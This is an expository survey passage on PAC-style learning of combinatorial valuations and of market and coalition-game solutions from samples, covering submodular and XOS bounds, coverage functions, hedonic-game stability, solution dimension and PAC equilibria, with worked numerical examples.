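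Unit-demand valuations need a different rule, which Balcan and colleagues give in *Learning Valuation Functions*. The learner estimates each good at the lowest value among the sampled bundles that contain it, or at zero if no sample does. If flats A and B together are worth 5 to a tenant, and B and C together are worth 3, the estimates are 5 for A and 3 each for B and C. Each sampled good's estimate is at least its true value and at most the value of any sampled bundle containing it, so the estimates reproduce every sampled value exactly. Each estimate is either zero or the true value of one of the k goods, so there are at most (k + 1)^k possible results. For 30 goods and the same 5% tolerances, the bound for finite classes gives 2,121 samples. The rule can overestimate single goods (flat C may be worthless to the tenant), so an equilibrium computed from the estimates may not be an equilibrium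 for the real buyers.

The unit-demand rule extends to buyers with several needs, such as a traveller who wants one plane ticket, one hotel room and one rental car, and adds up the values of the best of each. Valuations that combine unit-demand valuations in this way, with each good used for only one need, form the class OXS, which lies inside gross substitutes. With R needs, a bundle is worth as much as the best group of at most R goods in it, so the learner can treat every such group as a single good and apply the same rule. For 30 goods and three needs there are 4,525 groups, and the bound rises to about 762,000 samples.

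### Submodular valuations with a multiplicative error

For richer classes, exact prediction is too much to ask. Balcan and Harvey (2010), in *Submodular Functions*, introduced a weaker standard, probably mostly approximately correct (PMAC) learning. A learner meets it with factor α if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, the estimate f satisfies

f(S) ≤ v(S) ≤ α · f(S)

for all but a share ε of new bundles S. The number of samples and the computing time must both be polynomial in k, 1/ε and 1/δ. With α = 1 this is PAC learning. With α = 2, a bundle worth 100 must get an estimate between 50 and 100.

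Statisticians more often measure the average error. Balcan and Harvey point out that this average can be the same whether predictions are moderately wrong on every bundle or perfect on most bundles and far off on a few. PMAC learning has separate parameters for the size of the errors and how many bundles they affect.

Balcan and Harvey's algorithm learns any submodular valuation over k goods to within a factor of √(k + 1). It uses a result that Goemans and colleagues proved in 2009. For every submodular valuation v, the goods can be given weights so that the total weight w(S) of any bundle S satisfies w(S) ≤ v(S)² ≤ k · w(S). For example, if every good adds 1 to the buyer's value, weights of 1 satisfy these bounds, because |S| ≤ |S|² ≤ k|S|. If any single good is worth 1 and further goods add nothing, weights of 1/k satisfy them, because |S|/k ≤ 1 ≤ |S| for every nonempty bundle.

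The proof treats each additive valuation as a point in k-dimensional space and takes the region of those that value no bundle S above v(S). If v is submodular, v(S) is the highest value that any point in this region gives to S. By a theorem of Fritz John, the region contains an ellipsoid that covers it when stretched by a factor of √k. The highest value that any point in the ellipsoid gives to S is the square root of a sum of weights, one for each good in S.

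The learner still has to find suitable weights from the samples. For each sampled bundle S with a positive value, it flips a coin. On heads it records the bundle with the number v(S)², labelled "low", and on tails with (k + 1) · v(S)², labelled "high". Goemans and colleagues' weights, multiplied by k + ½, give every bundle a total strictly between its low and high numbers. Linear programming can find weights that do this for the samples, and the solution is a linear separator, a flat boundary between the two kinds of records. By standard PAC bounds, a separator that fits enough samples is right about most new bundles. If it is right about both numbers for a new bundle S, the total u(S) it gives S lies between v(S)² and (k + 1) · v(S)². The estimate √(u(S)/(k + 1)) then lies between v(S)/√(k + 1) and v(S).

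Worthless bundles need separate treatment because a positive estimate is never within a multiplicative factor of zero. If a valuation is submodular, the union of two worthless bundles is also worthless. The learner therefore predicts zero for every bundle contained in the union of the worthless sampled bundles.

Balcan and Harvey prove that (48k/ε) ln(9k/(δε)) samples are enough to estimate a submodular valuation over k goods within a factor of √(k + 1) on all but a share ε of bundles, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 30 goods and ε = δ = 5%, this is about 334,000 samples and a factor of 5.6, so a bundle worth 100 could get an estimate of 18. If the true valuation is only within a factor β of a submodular one, the estimate is within a factor of β√(k + 1). If a share η of bundles have arbitrary values, the original factor still holds for all but a share η + ε, but the number of samples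 grows with 1/ε² and the method must find the best linear separator, which is NP-hard.

### Why no learner does much better on every distribution

Balcan and Harvey also proved that no learner with polynomially many samples can achieve a factor that grows more slowly than k^(1/3)/log k on every distribution. Their proof uses matroids, which designate some sets of goods as independent. Every subset of an independent set is independent, and if one independent set is smaller than another, some good from the larger can be added to the smaller while keeping it independent. The rank of a bundle is the size of its largest independent subset, and all rank functions are submodular. As a valuation, the rank counts how many goods in the bundle the buyer can use at once. For example, if the goods come in categories and the buyer can use at most two from each, the usable sets form a matroid.

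To hide information from the learner, Balcan and Harvey look for a family of bundles with k^(1/3) goods each, in which the number of bundles grows faster than any polynomial in k. For every way of labelling these bundles "high" or "low", some matroid must give the high bundles full rank and the low ones a much smaller rank. If the labels are random and the samples come from this family, the learner can infer nothing from the samples about the labels of bundles it has not seen.

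Limiting the number of usable goods from each low bundle would be enough if the bundles did not overlap, but k goods contain at most k non-overlapping bundles, and a learner could sample them all. When bundles overlap, these limits can break the matroid rules. Suppose there are five goods, and the buyer can use at most two from each of the bundles {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}. The sets {1, 2, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 4} both satisfy these limits, and neither can gain another good. In a matroid, the smaller set could always gain one. Adding a third limit of 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 usable goods from the two bundles together fixes this example.

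The general construction limits every union of a modest number of low bundles in the same way and subtracts the overlaps. Balcan and Harvey keep the overlaps small by choosing the bundles with an expander graph, a network whose connections are spread out evenly. With N bundles, a low bundle has rank 8 log₂ N and a high one has rank k^(1/3). For any learner, the family contains a valuation for which, with probability at least 1/8, the learner's estimates fall outside the required factor on at least a quarter of new bundles. This lower bound holds even if the learner knows the distribution and can ask for the value of any bundle.

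This result is asymptotic and has little bearing on markets of ordinary size. Against a learner with k² samples, the construction requires 8(2 log₂ k + 3) < k^(1/3), which first holds at about 90 million goods.

Balcan and colleagues extended the lower bound to gross substitutes by proving that every matroid rank function belongs to that class. Their proof uses a known test on three goods, which can be split into a pair and a single good in three ways. Each split gives a sum, the added value of the pair plus that of the single good, given what the buyer already has. A valuation is gross substitutes exactly when, for any three goods and whatever the buyer already has, no sum is larger than both of the others. Matroid rank functions always pass this test. Sampled values therefore do not determine the valuations in gross substitutes, the class in which an equilibrium is certain to exist. Balcan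 and Harvey's construction also shows that some valuations in the class have no short description, even an approximate one, so no compact bidding language can express every gross substitutes valuation. This answered an open question in economics.

A gap remains between the upper bound of about √k and the lower bound of about k^(1/3). *Sketching stochastic valuation functions* (2022) still cites k^(1/3) as the limit for matroid rank functions.

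The lower bound depends on goods that lose almost all their value when the buyer has others. The curvature κ of a submodular valuation is the largest share of its stand-alone value that a good can lose this way. *Curvature and Optimal Algorithms for Learning and Minimizing Submodular Functions* (2013) shows that the lower bound becomes, up to logarithmic factors, k^(1/3)/(1 + (k^(1/3) − 1)(1 − κ)). This never exceeds 1/(1 − κ), which is at most 2 if no good loses more than half its value. Each good in a bundle then adds at least half its stand-alone value, so half the sum of the stand-alone values is within a factor of 2 of the bundle's value and never exceeds it.

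### When goods enter bundles independently

The lower bound requires a distribution concentrated on unusual, overlapping bundles. Balcan and Harvey obtained an approximation factor that does not grow with the number of goods under a product distribution, where each good is included in a bundle independently of the others. They assume that an extra good never adds more than 1 to a bundle's value and that every bundle with any value is worth at least 1, as with matroid rank functions.

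The algorithm averages the sampled values. If the average is high, it predicts a quarter of the average for every bundle. If the average is low, it predicts 0 for bundles inside the union of the worthless samples and 1 for all others. This works because, under these assumptions, the values of random bundles typically deviate from their mean by only about its square root. Without submodularity, the deviation could be as large as √k. When the average is high, the approximation factor is 8, and 16 ln(1/δ) samples are enough regardless of the number of goods, or 48 for δ = 5%. When the average is low, the factor is 26,000 · ln(1/ε).

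With ε at 5%, the proof covers the high case only when the mean is above about 31,600, which requires at least that many goods. In smaller markets, the proof guarantees accuracy only within a factor of about 78,000, while predicting 1 for every bundle with any value is never wrong by more than a factor of k. Predicting the same value for nearly every bundle is also of little use for finding an equilibrium, because it doesn't show which of two bundles a buyer prefers.

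### XOS and subadditive valuations

An XOS valuation is the maximum of several additive valuations, so the ellipsoid argument applies directly. Balcan and colleagues use it to learn XOS valuations to within a factor of about √k. Any subadditive valuation is within a factor of about ln k of some XOS valuation, so subadditive valuations can be learned to within a factor of about √k · ln k.

For these two classes the lower bound nearly matches the upper bound. *Sketching Valuation Functions* (Badanidiyuru, Dobzinski and colleagues, 2011) gives a construction that also works at moderate sizes. Suppose a shop sells 31 types of product in 31 versions each, or 961 goods, with types and versions numbered from 0 to 30. Each polynomial P of degree at most 3, calculated modulo 31, defines a bundle that contains version P(x) of each type x. Any two of these 31⁴ = 923,521 bundles share at most three goods,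 because two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at no more than three values of x.

Suppose a buyer has a secret list of favourites among these bundles and values any bundle by its largest overlap with a favourite. This valuation is XOS. A favourite is worth 31, and any other bundle in the family is worth at most 3. A learner with 100,000 samples has seen at most 11% of the family and cannot tell from them which of the remaining bundles are favourites. An estimate that allows for an unseen bundle being either a favourite or not must have an approximation factor of at least 31/3, or about 10.

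The secret list makes this buyer hard to learn, and buyers with short lists are easier. If an XOS valuation is the highest of only R additive ones, Balcan and colleagues learn it to within a factor of R^η for any η > 0, in time k^(O(1/η)). Suppose a traveller values a bundle at what it is worth in the best of 16 cities. The average of the fourth powers of the 16 cities' values is between one sixteenth of the highest fourth power and all of it, so its fourth root is between half the true value and the true value. That average is a polynomial of degree four in the goods, with 31,930 terms when there are 30 goods, and the separator method can learn it by treating each term as a good.

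Two other restrictions also give a constant factor. In the first, the traveller can choose among many cities, but each has at most R attractions. The unit-demand rule is then accurate to within a factor slightly above R. In the second, a buyer such as an aircraft maker needs many kinds of component, each sold by at most R competing suppliers, and values a bundle by adding up the value of the best component of each kind. The sum of the single goods' values is then within a factor of R of the true value, so the separator can learn the valuation without squaring.

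### Learning from accepted and refused prices

Balcan and colleagues also consider a seller who offers each sampled bundle at a price and observes only whether the buyer accepts. The seller picks each price at random from a list in which every price is a fixed percentage above the one before. If values range from 1 to 1,000 and each price is 10% above the last, the list has 74 prices. Each offer has a 1 in 74 chance of being at the price just below the bundle's value, and the same chance of being at the price just above it.

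Offers priced close to a buyer's value are almost as informative as the value itself. In the separator method, an accepted price replaces the "low" number, and a refused price, scaled up, replaces the "high" one. The seller does not know which offers were close, but can use every answer because they all fit the same separator. The approximation factor is multiplied by only 1 + η, for any chosen η up to 1, so the factors of about √k for submodular and XOS valuations barely change. The number of samples grows roughly with the logarithm of the highest possible value. A shop can also keep its usual prices for most offers and use random prices for a small share, but it then needs more offers in total.

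### Enough samples but too much computation

Some valuations are hard to learn because the samples contain too little information, and others because the calculation takes too long. Badanidiyuru and colleagues separate the two problems with sketches. An α-sketch is a description, of length polynomial in k, that gives the value of every bundle within a factor α. If every valuation in a class has an α-sketch of at most l bits, a learner with unlimited computing time can PMAC-learn the class with factor α from O((l + ln(1/δ))/ε) samples. The proof uses the finite-class argument again, since there are at most about 2^l sketches and the learner picks one that fits all the samples.

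Sparse valuations can be learned from few samples. For example, a polynomial with 20 terms, where each term can involve any group of the 30 goods and has a 10-bit coefficient, can be described in 20 × (30 + 10) = 800 bits. With 5% tolerances, about 11,150 samples are therefore enough for exact prediction. The learner does not need to know in advance which of the billion possible terms appear, but searching through all the candidate polynomials would be infeasible.

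Coverage valuations are a more important case. Each good covers part of a population, and a bundle is worth the total weight of everyone it covers, as with a phone company's radio licences. Badanidiyuru and colleagues sketch such a valuation by surveying 27k²/γ² people drawn at random, favouring those who make up a large part of some licence's coverage so that small licences are represented too. With high probability, the reweighted survey gives the value of every bundle within a factor of 1 + γ. By the sketching argument, polynomially many sampled bundles are enough to learn coverage valuations this accurately on any distribution. The same holds for OXS valuations, which can be described exactly with about k² numbers.

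No fast algorithm is known for learning coverage valuations when the sampled bundles can come from any distribution. Feldman and Kothari (2013), in *Learning Coverage Functions and Private Release of Marginals*, prove that such an algorithm would also solve the long-standing problem of learning logical formulas that list conditions of which at most one can hold at a time. The best known algorithm for that problem takes time exponential in roughly k^(1/3). Bhaskar and Kumar (2019), in *The Complexity of Partial Function Extension for Coverage Functions*, show that it is NP-complete to decide whether any coverage valuation fits a given list of bundles and values.

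The calculation becomes fast if all bundles are equally likely. In that case, Feldman and Kothari learn coverage valuations to within a factor of 1 + γ, from a number of samples that grows with log k and, up to logarithmic factors, with 1/(γε)⁴. One reason is that a coverage valuation is close to a junta, a function that depends on only a few of its inputs. A few goods matter individually, and the effects of the others average out in a random bundle. If the highest value is 1, on the order of 1/ε² goods are enough to predict values with an average error of ε, so an error of 0.1 takes on the order of a hundred goods, however many are on sale.

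Feldman and Kothari report that Feldman and Vondrák similarly approximated any submodular valuation using only on the order of ln(1/ε)/ε² goods. This gives an approximation factor of 1 + γ in time polynomial in k but exponential in roughly 1/(γε)². *Representation, Approximation and Learning of Submodular Functions Using Low-rank Decision Trees* (2013) gives an algorithm for predictions with a small average error. Its running time is exponential in 1/ε⁴, so for an error of 0.1 the exponent is on the order of 10,000. Some exponential dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable for submodular valuations, even when all bundles are equally likely, but not for coverage valuations.

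Buyers may also find it easier to compare bundles than to name values. *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) shows that about k³/ε⁵ comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to predict which of two bundles a buyer with a coverage valuation prefers. The guarantee covers pairs whose values differ by a factor of at least 1 + ε, and the method assumes a subroutine that finds the best linear separator. Comparisons suit budget markets well because only buyers' rankings of bundles matter there.

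Letting the learner choose the bundles does not always help. Balcan and colleagues proved that a learner using polynomially many value queries cannot estimate every bundle's value to within a factor better than about √k, even for OXS valuations. In their example, each good adds 1 up to a limit, except that goods from one secret set stop adding value much sooner. A query reveals the secret set only if the queried bundle contains unusually many goods from it. A learner with random samples does better on OXS valuations because it is allowed to be wrong on rare bundles. *Active Value Querying to Minimize Additive Error in Subadditive Set Function Learning* (2026) also lets the learner choose the queries, but measures the error as a difference instead of a ratio.

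### Valuations with complements

Most of these classes exclude complements. *Learning Set Functions with Limited Complementarity* (Zhang, 2019) measures how complementary a valuation is by a degree d, the size of the largest group of goods that the buyer must have in full before some other good reaches its highest added value. Submodular valuations have degree 0. If a pen is useless without paper and there are no other complements, the degree is 1.

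Zhang extends Balcan and Harvey's algorithm for product distributions to these valuations, and the factor becomes proportional to (d + 1)² ln(1/ε). Worthless bundles are the difficult part because the learner can no longer assume that their union is worthless. For example, a pen and paper may each be worth nothing alone but have value together. Zhang proves that a bundle is worthless exactly when every group of at most d + 1 goods in it is worthless. The learner keeps a list of groups of this size that have appeared in worthless samples, and predicts zero only if every such group in the new bundle is on the list.

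This takes on the order of (d + 1) · k^(d+1) ln(k/δ)/ε samples, so each extra degree multiplies the number by more than k. The dependence on k is close to the best possible for any approximation factor. To see why, suppose each group of d + 1 goods is worth 1 or 0 at random, smaller groups are worthless, and a larger bundle is worth 1 if it contains a group worth 1. If bundles have d + 1 goods on average, a constant share have exactly d + 1, and each sample reveals the value of only a few groups.

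The difficulty of learning a valuation depends on more than its degree. A single-minded buyer who wants ten goods has degree 9, yet the intersection rule learns the buyer's valuation from few samples because the one wanted set determines all of it. In Zhang's lower bound, by contrast, every group of d + 1 goods can be valuable or worthless independently of the others.

Zhang also simulated valuations over 1,000 goods, with degrees from 0 to 15 on a related measure. Bundles included each good with probability one half. Even at degree 15, most bundles were worth between 6 and 14, so one fixed estimate would be within a factor of about 2.3 of most values. This suggests that the theoretical factors are pessimistic for such bundles, although the simulation tested how closely the values cluster and did not run the learning algorithm.

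### Results by class

The table leaves out constants, and "exact" means a factor of 1. "Any" distribution means the learner must succeed whatever distribution the bundles come from. The lower bounds apply to learners that use polynomially many samples, unless otherwise noted.

| Class | Factor achievable | Lower bound | Distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Exact | None | Any | Span argument |
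| Unit-demand | Exact | None | Any | Balcan and colleagues |
| OXS with R needs, R fixed | Exact, with about k^R samples | None | Any | Balcan and colleagues |
| OXS | 1 + γ, with unlimited computing time | None known for this task | Any | Badanidiyuru and colleagues |
| Coverage | 1 + γ, with unlimited computing time | Fast learning would solve a hard problem about logical formulas | Any | Badanidiyuru and colleagues; Feldman and Kothari |
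| Coverage | 1 + γ | None | All bundles equally likely | Feldman and Kothari |
| Gross substitutes | √k | k^(1/3)/log k | Any | Balcan and Harvey; Balcan and colleagues |
| Submodular | √k | k^(1/3)/log k | Any | Balcan and Harvey |
| Submodular, each good adds at most 1 and positive values are at least 1 | log(1/ε) | None given | Product | Balcan and Harvey |
| XOS, highest of R additive valuations | R^η, in time k^(O(1/η)) | None given | Any | Balcan and colleagues |
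| XOS | √k | √k/log k | Any | Balcan and colleagues |
| Subadditive | √k · log k | √k/log k | Any | Balcan and colleagues |
| Complements of degree d, each good adds at most 1 and positive values are at least 1 | (d + 1)² log(1/ε), with about k^(d+1) samples | About k^(d+1) samples for any factor | Product | Zhang |

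## Learning a market outcome without learning the valuations, 2015 to 2020

A learner can sometimes solve a problem from samples without learning the function behind them. Jha and Zick give the example of finding a maximum. Suppose a learner sees a buyer's values for m randomly drawn bundles and wants a bundle that the buyer likes at least as much as almost any other. If the valuation follows no pattern, predicting it takes exponentially many samples. But the learner can find a good bundle by taking the sampled bundle with the highest value. Bundles worth more than this one can make up more than a share ε of the distribution only if all m samples missed the best share ε, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 0.1, 29 samples are enough to keep this probability below δ = 0.05, for any valuation over any number of goods.

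The chosen bundle may still be worth far less to the buyer than the best one. If the buyer places a very high value on one bundle in a billion, the samples will almost certainly not include it. The guarantee compares the choice only with bundles that the distribution tends to produce.

Viswanathan (2021), in *Computing using Samples*, calls this approach direct learning and contrasts it with indirect learning, which estimates the valuations first and then solves the problem for the estimates. Indirect learning can need too many samples. Even when it does not, an exact solution for the estimated valuations may be a poor solution for the real ones.

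### Dividing money among coalitions

Researchers studied direct learning in coalition games before they studied it in markets. In a coalition game, every group S of the n players could earn some amount v(S) on its own, and the players have to divide what they earn together. A division is in the core if every group receives at least what it could earn alone, so that no group gains by leaving. Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015), in *Learning Cooperative Games*, give the example of a department head who wants to divide bonuses in this way. She would need to know what each of the 2^n subsets of her staff could have earned.

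The method uses only the groups in the samples. It finds the payments with the smallest total that give each sampled group at least its value, which is a linear program with one constraint per sample. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara earn 12 together, while Ann and Ben could earn 8 on their own, Ben and Cara 7, and Cara 2. Payments of 5, 3 and 4 are in the core. If the samples contain only Ann and Ben together and Cara alone, the program may return payments of 8, 0 and 2. Ben and Cara would then earn more by leaving together, but after many samples without their group, the learner can be confident that the group is rare.

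The number of samples needed grows only in proportion to the number of players, because a division consists of one number per player and each constraint is linear in those numbers. This holds for every coalition game, including games that take exponentially many samples to learn. Procaccia and Rosenschein showed in 2006 that such games exist even when every group's value is 0 or 1.

A learner could also satisfy every group by paying each player the full earnings of the whole team. Minimising the total payment rules this out. Because the program has fewer constraints than the full problem, its total is never higher than the smallest total that would satisfy all 2^n groups. If the core is not empty, the program's total is therefore at most what the players earn together.

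*Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) applies the direct approach to dividing costs in every game with a non-empty core. It also proves that, in general, no method can come close to satisfying all groups at once, so the guarantee must leave some groups out. Stronger assumptions can remove this limit. *Learning the Expected Core of Strictly Convex Stochastic Cooperative Games* (2024) studies games with random values in which, on average, players add strictly more to larger groups. If the core also has a large enough interior, a polynomial number of samples is enough to find a division in the core of the average game with probability at least 1 − δ.

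### Dividing people into groups

In a hedonic game, players split into groups and each player cares only about who is in their own group. A group blocks a partition if all its members prefer that group to the ones the partition puts them in, and a partition is stable if no group blocks it. In *Learning Hedonic Games* (2017), Sliwinski and Zick called a partition PAC-stable if a newly sampled group blocks it with probability less than ε. They found that it can be possible to learn the preferences but not a stable partition, and vice versa.

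Suppose each player values a group at the sum of their values for its other members. These preferences are additive, so they are easy to learn. Suppose also that five people sit in a circle, each values the next person at 2 and the previous person at 1, and the distribution produces only the five pairs of neighbours. The learner soon knows every value between neighbours but nothing about the other values. If people like their non-neighbours, all five should form one group. If they value each non-neighbour at −4, no stable partition exists. In any group of three or more, somebody would rather be alone. If everyone is in a pair or alone, at least one person is alone, and the person before them in the circle would rather pair with them. The learner cannot tell from any number of samples whether to propose the single group or report that no partition is stable.

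Learning the preferences first and then choosing a partition that is stable under the estimates does work if the estimates never exceed the true values of the groups in that partition. Suppose a group S blocks the partition in the true game. Each member then values S more than their assigned group, whose true value to them is at least its estimated value. If the estimates for S are correct, S also blocks the partition in the estimated game, which contradicts its stability there. So only groups with wrong estimates can block the partition, and their total probability under the distribution is at most ε.

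Even estimates that are never too high may not be enough to find a stable partition. If players judge a group by its least-liked member, a learner can get such estimates by taking Ann's value for Ben to be the highest value she gave to any sampled group that contained him. But the estimated game may have no stable partition when the true game has one. Sliwinski and Zick return to five people in a circle who each prefer the next person to the previous one. If persons 2 and 5 are each other's favourites, a stable partition pairs them, pairs 3 with 4, and leaves 1 alone. If 1 and 3 are each other's favourites instead, a stable partition pairs them, pairs 4 with 5, and leaves 2 alone. Both games produce the same samples of neighbouring pairs, but under any partition, in at least one of the games, some neighbouring pair would rather leave their groups and pair up.

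Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues (2023), in *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games*, turned this pattern into a general condition. For any sample, either a single partition is stable against all the sampled groups in every game that fits the sample, or no game that fits the sample has a partition that is stable against them all. A class of games that fails this condition does not allow PAC-stable partitions. The table combines their results with those of Sliwinski and Zick.

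| How a player judges a group | Preferences learnable | Stable partition learnable |
|---|---|---|
| By the sum of the values of its members | Yes | No |
| By that sum divided by the group's size | Yes | No |
| By its least-liked member | Yes | No |
| By its most-liked member, with smaller groups preferred in a tie | Yes | Yes, if the values show when two groups have the same favourite |
| By the favourite subset it contains | No | Yes, on a similar assumption |
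| By the subsets the player wants to avoid | No | Yes, if the learner knows each player's value for being alone |
| By the number of friends and enemies in it | Yes | Yes |
| By its size alone | Yes | No |

Many of the negative results depend on distributions that never produce most groups. Fioravanti and colleagues therefore considered distributions in which no group is more than λ times as likely as any other, for some constant λ. If players judge a group by its least-liked member, an algorithm can then learn a PAC-stable partition. Unless there are too few players for the chosen ε, it goes through the players and pairs each with their estimated favourite among those still available. This works because random groups are large and unattractive. If all groups are equally likely, a random group that includes Ann has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of leaving out all ten of the people she likes least,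 so nearly any partner is better for her than a random group. A random group is unlikely to want to leave the partition together, but two people who like each other more than their partners still might.

Computation also limits what can be learned. If ε is smaller than the probability of the rarest group, a PAC-stable partition is exactly stable. So if finding an exactly stable partition takes longer than any polynomial in 2^n, no efficient learner exists for the class, even when all groups are equally likely.

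Fioravanti and colleagues describe an application of PAC stability to voting records from the Israeli parliament, which compared the actual parties with the PAC-stable groups from a fitted game. *Noise Robust Core-Stable Coalitions of Hedonic Games* (2021) extends PAC stability to samples in which an unknown source of noise corrupts the players' values, and *Hedonic Neurons* (2025) applies it to groups of neurons in a language model. *Putting Gale & Shapley to Work* (Hosseini, Roy and Zhang, 2024) bounds the number of samples needed to reach an exactly stable matching when one side of the market has to learn its preferences over the other, as in an online labour market.

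### Solution dimension

Jha and Zick unified these problems in one theory. In it, each problem consists of an unknown game g, which can be any function or set of functions, and a set of possible solutions. They define a local loss λ(x, g, s), which is 1 if the point x reveals a fault in the solution s, and 0 otherwise. The true loss of s is the probability that a new point from the distribution reveals a fault.

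| Problem | Sampled point x | Solution s | The loss is 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | An input and its value | An input | The sampled input has a higher value |
| Coalition payments | A group and its earnings | A payment to each player | The group earns more than its members receive |
| Hedonic game | A group and its members' values | A partition | Every member prefers the group to their own |
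| Election | A candidate and the voters' opinions | A candidate | A majority prefers the sampled candidate |
| Market | A bundle and the buyers' values | A market outcome | Some buyer can afford the bundle and prefers it to their own |

A consistent solver is an algorithm that, for any samples, returns a solution with no loss on them. The theory uses the solution dimension, a relative of the VC dimension, to bound the number of samples needed for such a solution to also be good on new points. A set of points is shattered if, for some game g, every way of labelling the points 0 or 1 gives the losses of some solution on them. The solution dimension is the size of the largest shattered set. It reduces to the VC dimension in ordinary PAC learning, where solutions are hypotheses that make yes-or-no predictions and the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one.

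The game stays fixed while the solutions vary, so a complicated class of games can have a small solution dimension. For the maximum, the dimension is 1, because shattering two inputs would require one solution that only the first input beats and another that only the second beats. Each input's value would then have to be higher than the other's, which is impossible.

For hedonic games, the dimension is at most the number of players n. Suppose a set of groups is shattered. Then for each group in the set, there is a partition that every other group in the set blocks but this group does not. Some member of this group must like their place in the partition at least as much as the group. That member likes every other group in the set that contains them more than their place, because those groups block the partition. The member therefore likes this group less than any other group in the set that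 contains them. Each player can have only one such least-liked group, so the set has at most n groups.

If the solution dimension is d, the uniform convergence theorem states that for some constant α₁ and

m ≥ (α₁/ε²)(d + ln(1/δ)),

with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of samples that reveal a fault is within ε of the true loss for all solutions at once. The learner chooses a solution after seeing the samples, so a bound for one solution chosen in advance would not be enough. If a solution has no loss on the samples, its true loss is at most ε once

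m ≥ (α₂/ε)(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))

for another constant α₂. To prove the theorem, Jha and Zick hold the true game fixed. Each solution then gives a yes-or-no function of the sampled point, these functions have a VC dimension of at most d, and the standard theorems of learning theory apply.

A small dimension is not enough if no consistent solver exists, as in the circle of five example. For such cases, Jha and Zick suggest choosing the solution with the smallest worst-case loss over all the games that fit the samples. They also consider averaging the loss over those games if the learner has prior beliefs about which are likely.

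### The PAC equilibrium

Applied to a budget market, this gives the PAC equilibrium. The learner knows each buyer's budget bᵢ and sees every buyer's value for each of m sampled bundles. A market outcome that gives buyer i the bundle Aᵢ at prices p is an ε-PAC equilibrium if

Pr[for some buyer i, vᵢ(S) > vᵢ(Aᵢ) and p(S) ≤ bᵢ] < ε,

where S is a new bundle from the same distribution. An exact equilibrium meets this condition for every distribution and every ε.

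Consistency is harder to check here than in ordinary learning, where it can be checked from the samples alone. The loss of a market outcome on a sampled bundle also depends on how much each buyer values the bundle assigned to them, and the samples may not include that bundle.

Viswanathan and colleagues give an example with three goods, which could be rooms. Ann has a budget of 2, Ben has a budget of 1, and each cares only about the best room they get. Half the samples are rooms 1 and 2 together, worth 5 to Ann and 4 to Ben. The other half are room 3 alone, worth 3 to Ann and 2 to Ben. The unit-demand rule estimates that rooms 1 and 2 are each worth 5 to Ann and 4 to Ben. One equilibrium for these estimates gives Ann room 1 at a price of 2 and Ben room 2 at a price of 1, with room 3 for free.

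However, Ann's value of 5 may come entirely from room 2, with room 1 worth nothing to her. She would then prefer room 3, which she can afford and which makes up half of all new draws. If her value comes from room 1, the same outcome is fine. Rooms 1 and 2 always appear together, so more samples cannot distinguish these two cases, even though they require different assignments of single rooms.

A different outcome works in both cases. Ann gets both rooms for 1 each, and Ben gets room 3 for 1. Ann values her bundle at 5 whichever room she likes, so the learner does not need to know which one it is. Ben would prefer the pair but cannot afford it.

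The rule that estimates must never be too high carries over from hedonic games. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium for the estimates is an ε-PAC equilibrium for the real buyers if no estimate exceeds the true value of any bundle and each buyer's estimates are wrong on at most a share ε/n of the distribution. The unit-demand rule breaks the first condition when it sets the value of room 1 at 5. An estimate that is certain not to be too high must set both rooms at 0, which makes the pair worth 0 instead of 5, so it cannot match the samples.

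### How many samples a PAC equilibrium takes

Jha and Zick conclude that the solution dimension for market outcomes is of order k, the number of goods. In the form that Viswanathan and colleagues use, a consistent outcome is an ε-PAC equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of samples of order

(1/ε)(k ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)),

which does not depend on the number of buyers n.

The proof splits each buyer's loss into two conditions, that the buyer can afford a bundle and that they prefer it to their own. The first is a linear inequality in the k prices, and such inequalities have a dimension of order k. The second has dimension 1, as in the problem of finding a maximum. Jha and Zick argue that requiring both conditions takes no more samples than the harder one alone, and that the same is true of keeping all n buyers' losses small.

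These steps do not establish that the number of samples needed is independent of n. First, when the proof combines the two conditions, it bounds the error for all prices with the assignment held fixed, but the learner chooses the assignment after seeing the samples, so the bound has to cover all assignments at once. Second, the step from one buyer to n buyers shows only that each buyer's loss is below ε, while a PAC equilibrium limits the chance that any buyer objects, which could be as high as nε. Allowing each buyer only ε/n would solve the second problem but multiply the number of samples by about n.

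Counting outcomes gives a complete proof with a much smaller dependence on n. The calculation that follows is new and does not come from either paper. Take any M bundles, and hold the true valuations and budgets fixed. The losses on these bundles depend only on the assignment and on which of the bundles each buyer can afford. Each good goes to one of the n buyers or to nobody, so there are at most (n + 1)^k assignments. Affordability involves nM inequalities of the form p(S) ≤ bᵢ, all linear in the k prices. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a standard bound on how many patterns a class of limited VC dimension can produce, prices can satisfy these inequalities in at most (enM/k)^k different combinations, where e is 2.718… and nM is at least k. The number of different loss patterns is therefore at most

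(n + 1)^k · (enM/k)^k.

The rest is the usual double-sampling argument. Imagine drawing a second batch of m bundles after the first. If an outcome has no loss on the first batch but a true loss above ε, then with probability at least one half the second batch reveals at least εm/2 faults, provided that m is at least 8/ε. All 2m draws come from the same distribution, so their order is random, and the chance that every fault lands in the second batch is at most 2^(−εm/2). Setting M = 2m and adding up over all the patterns shows that the learner succeeds if

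2 · (n + 1)^k · (2enm/k)^k · 2^(−εm/2) ≤ δ.

Solving for m gives a number of samples of order

(1/ε)(k ln n + k ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)).

With 10 goods, 5 buyers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 3,245 samples. With 50 buyers, it rises only to 4,630. Ten goods form 1,024 bundles, so at this size it would be easier to ask the buyers for all their values. With 30 goods and 5 buyers, the bound is about 9,500 samples, while there are more than a billion bundles.

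The same count applies to a quasi-linear market because, for a given assignment, buyer i prefers S to Aᵢ when p(S) − p(Aᵢ) < vᵢ(S) − vᵢ(Aᵢ), which is again a linear inequality in the prices. The count gives only an upper bound, and the number of samples actually needed may not grow with n.

None of these bounds depends on the class of valuations. Learning a consistent outcome takes no more samples for submodular buyers than for additive buyers, even though no polynomial number of samples is enough to learn every submodular valuation to within a constant factor. The class does matter for finding a consistent outcome, because it determines what a learner can infer about bundles outside the samples.

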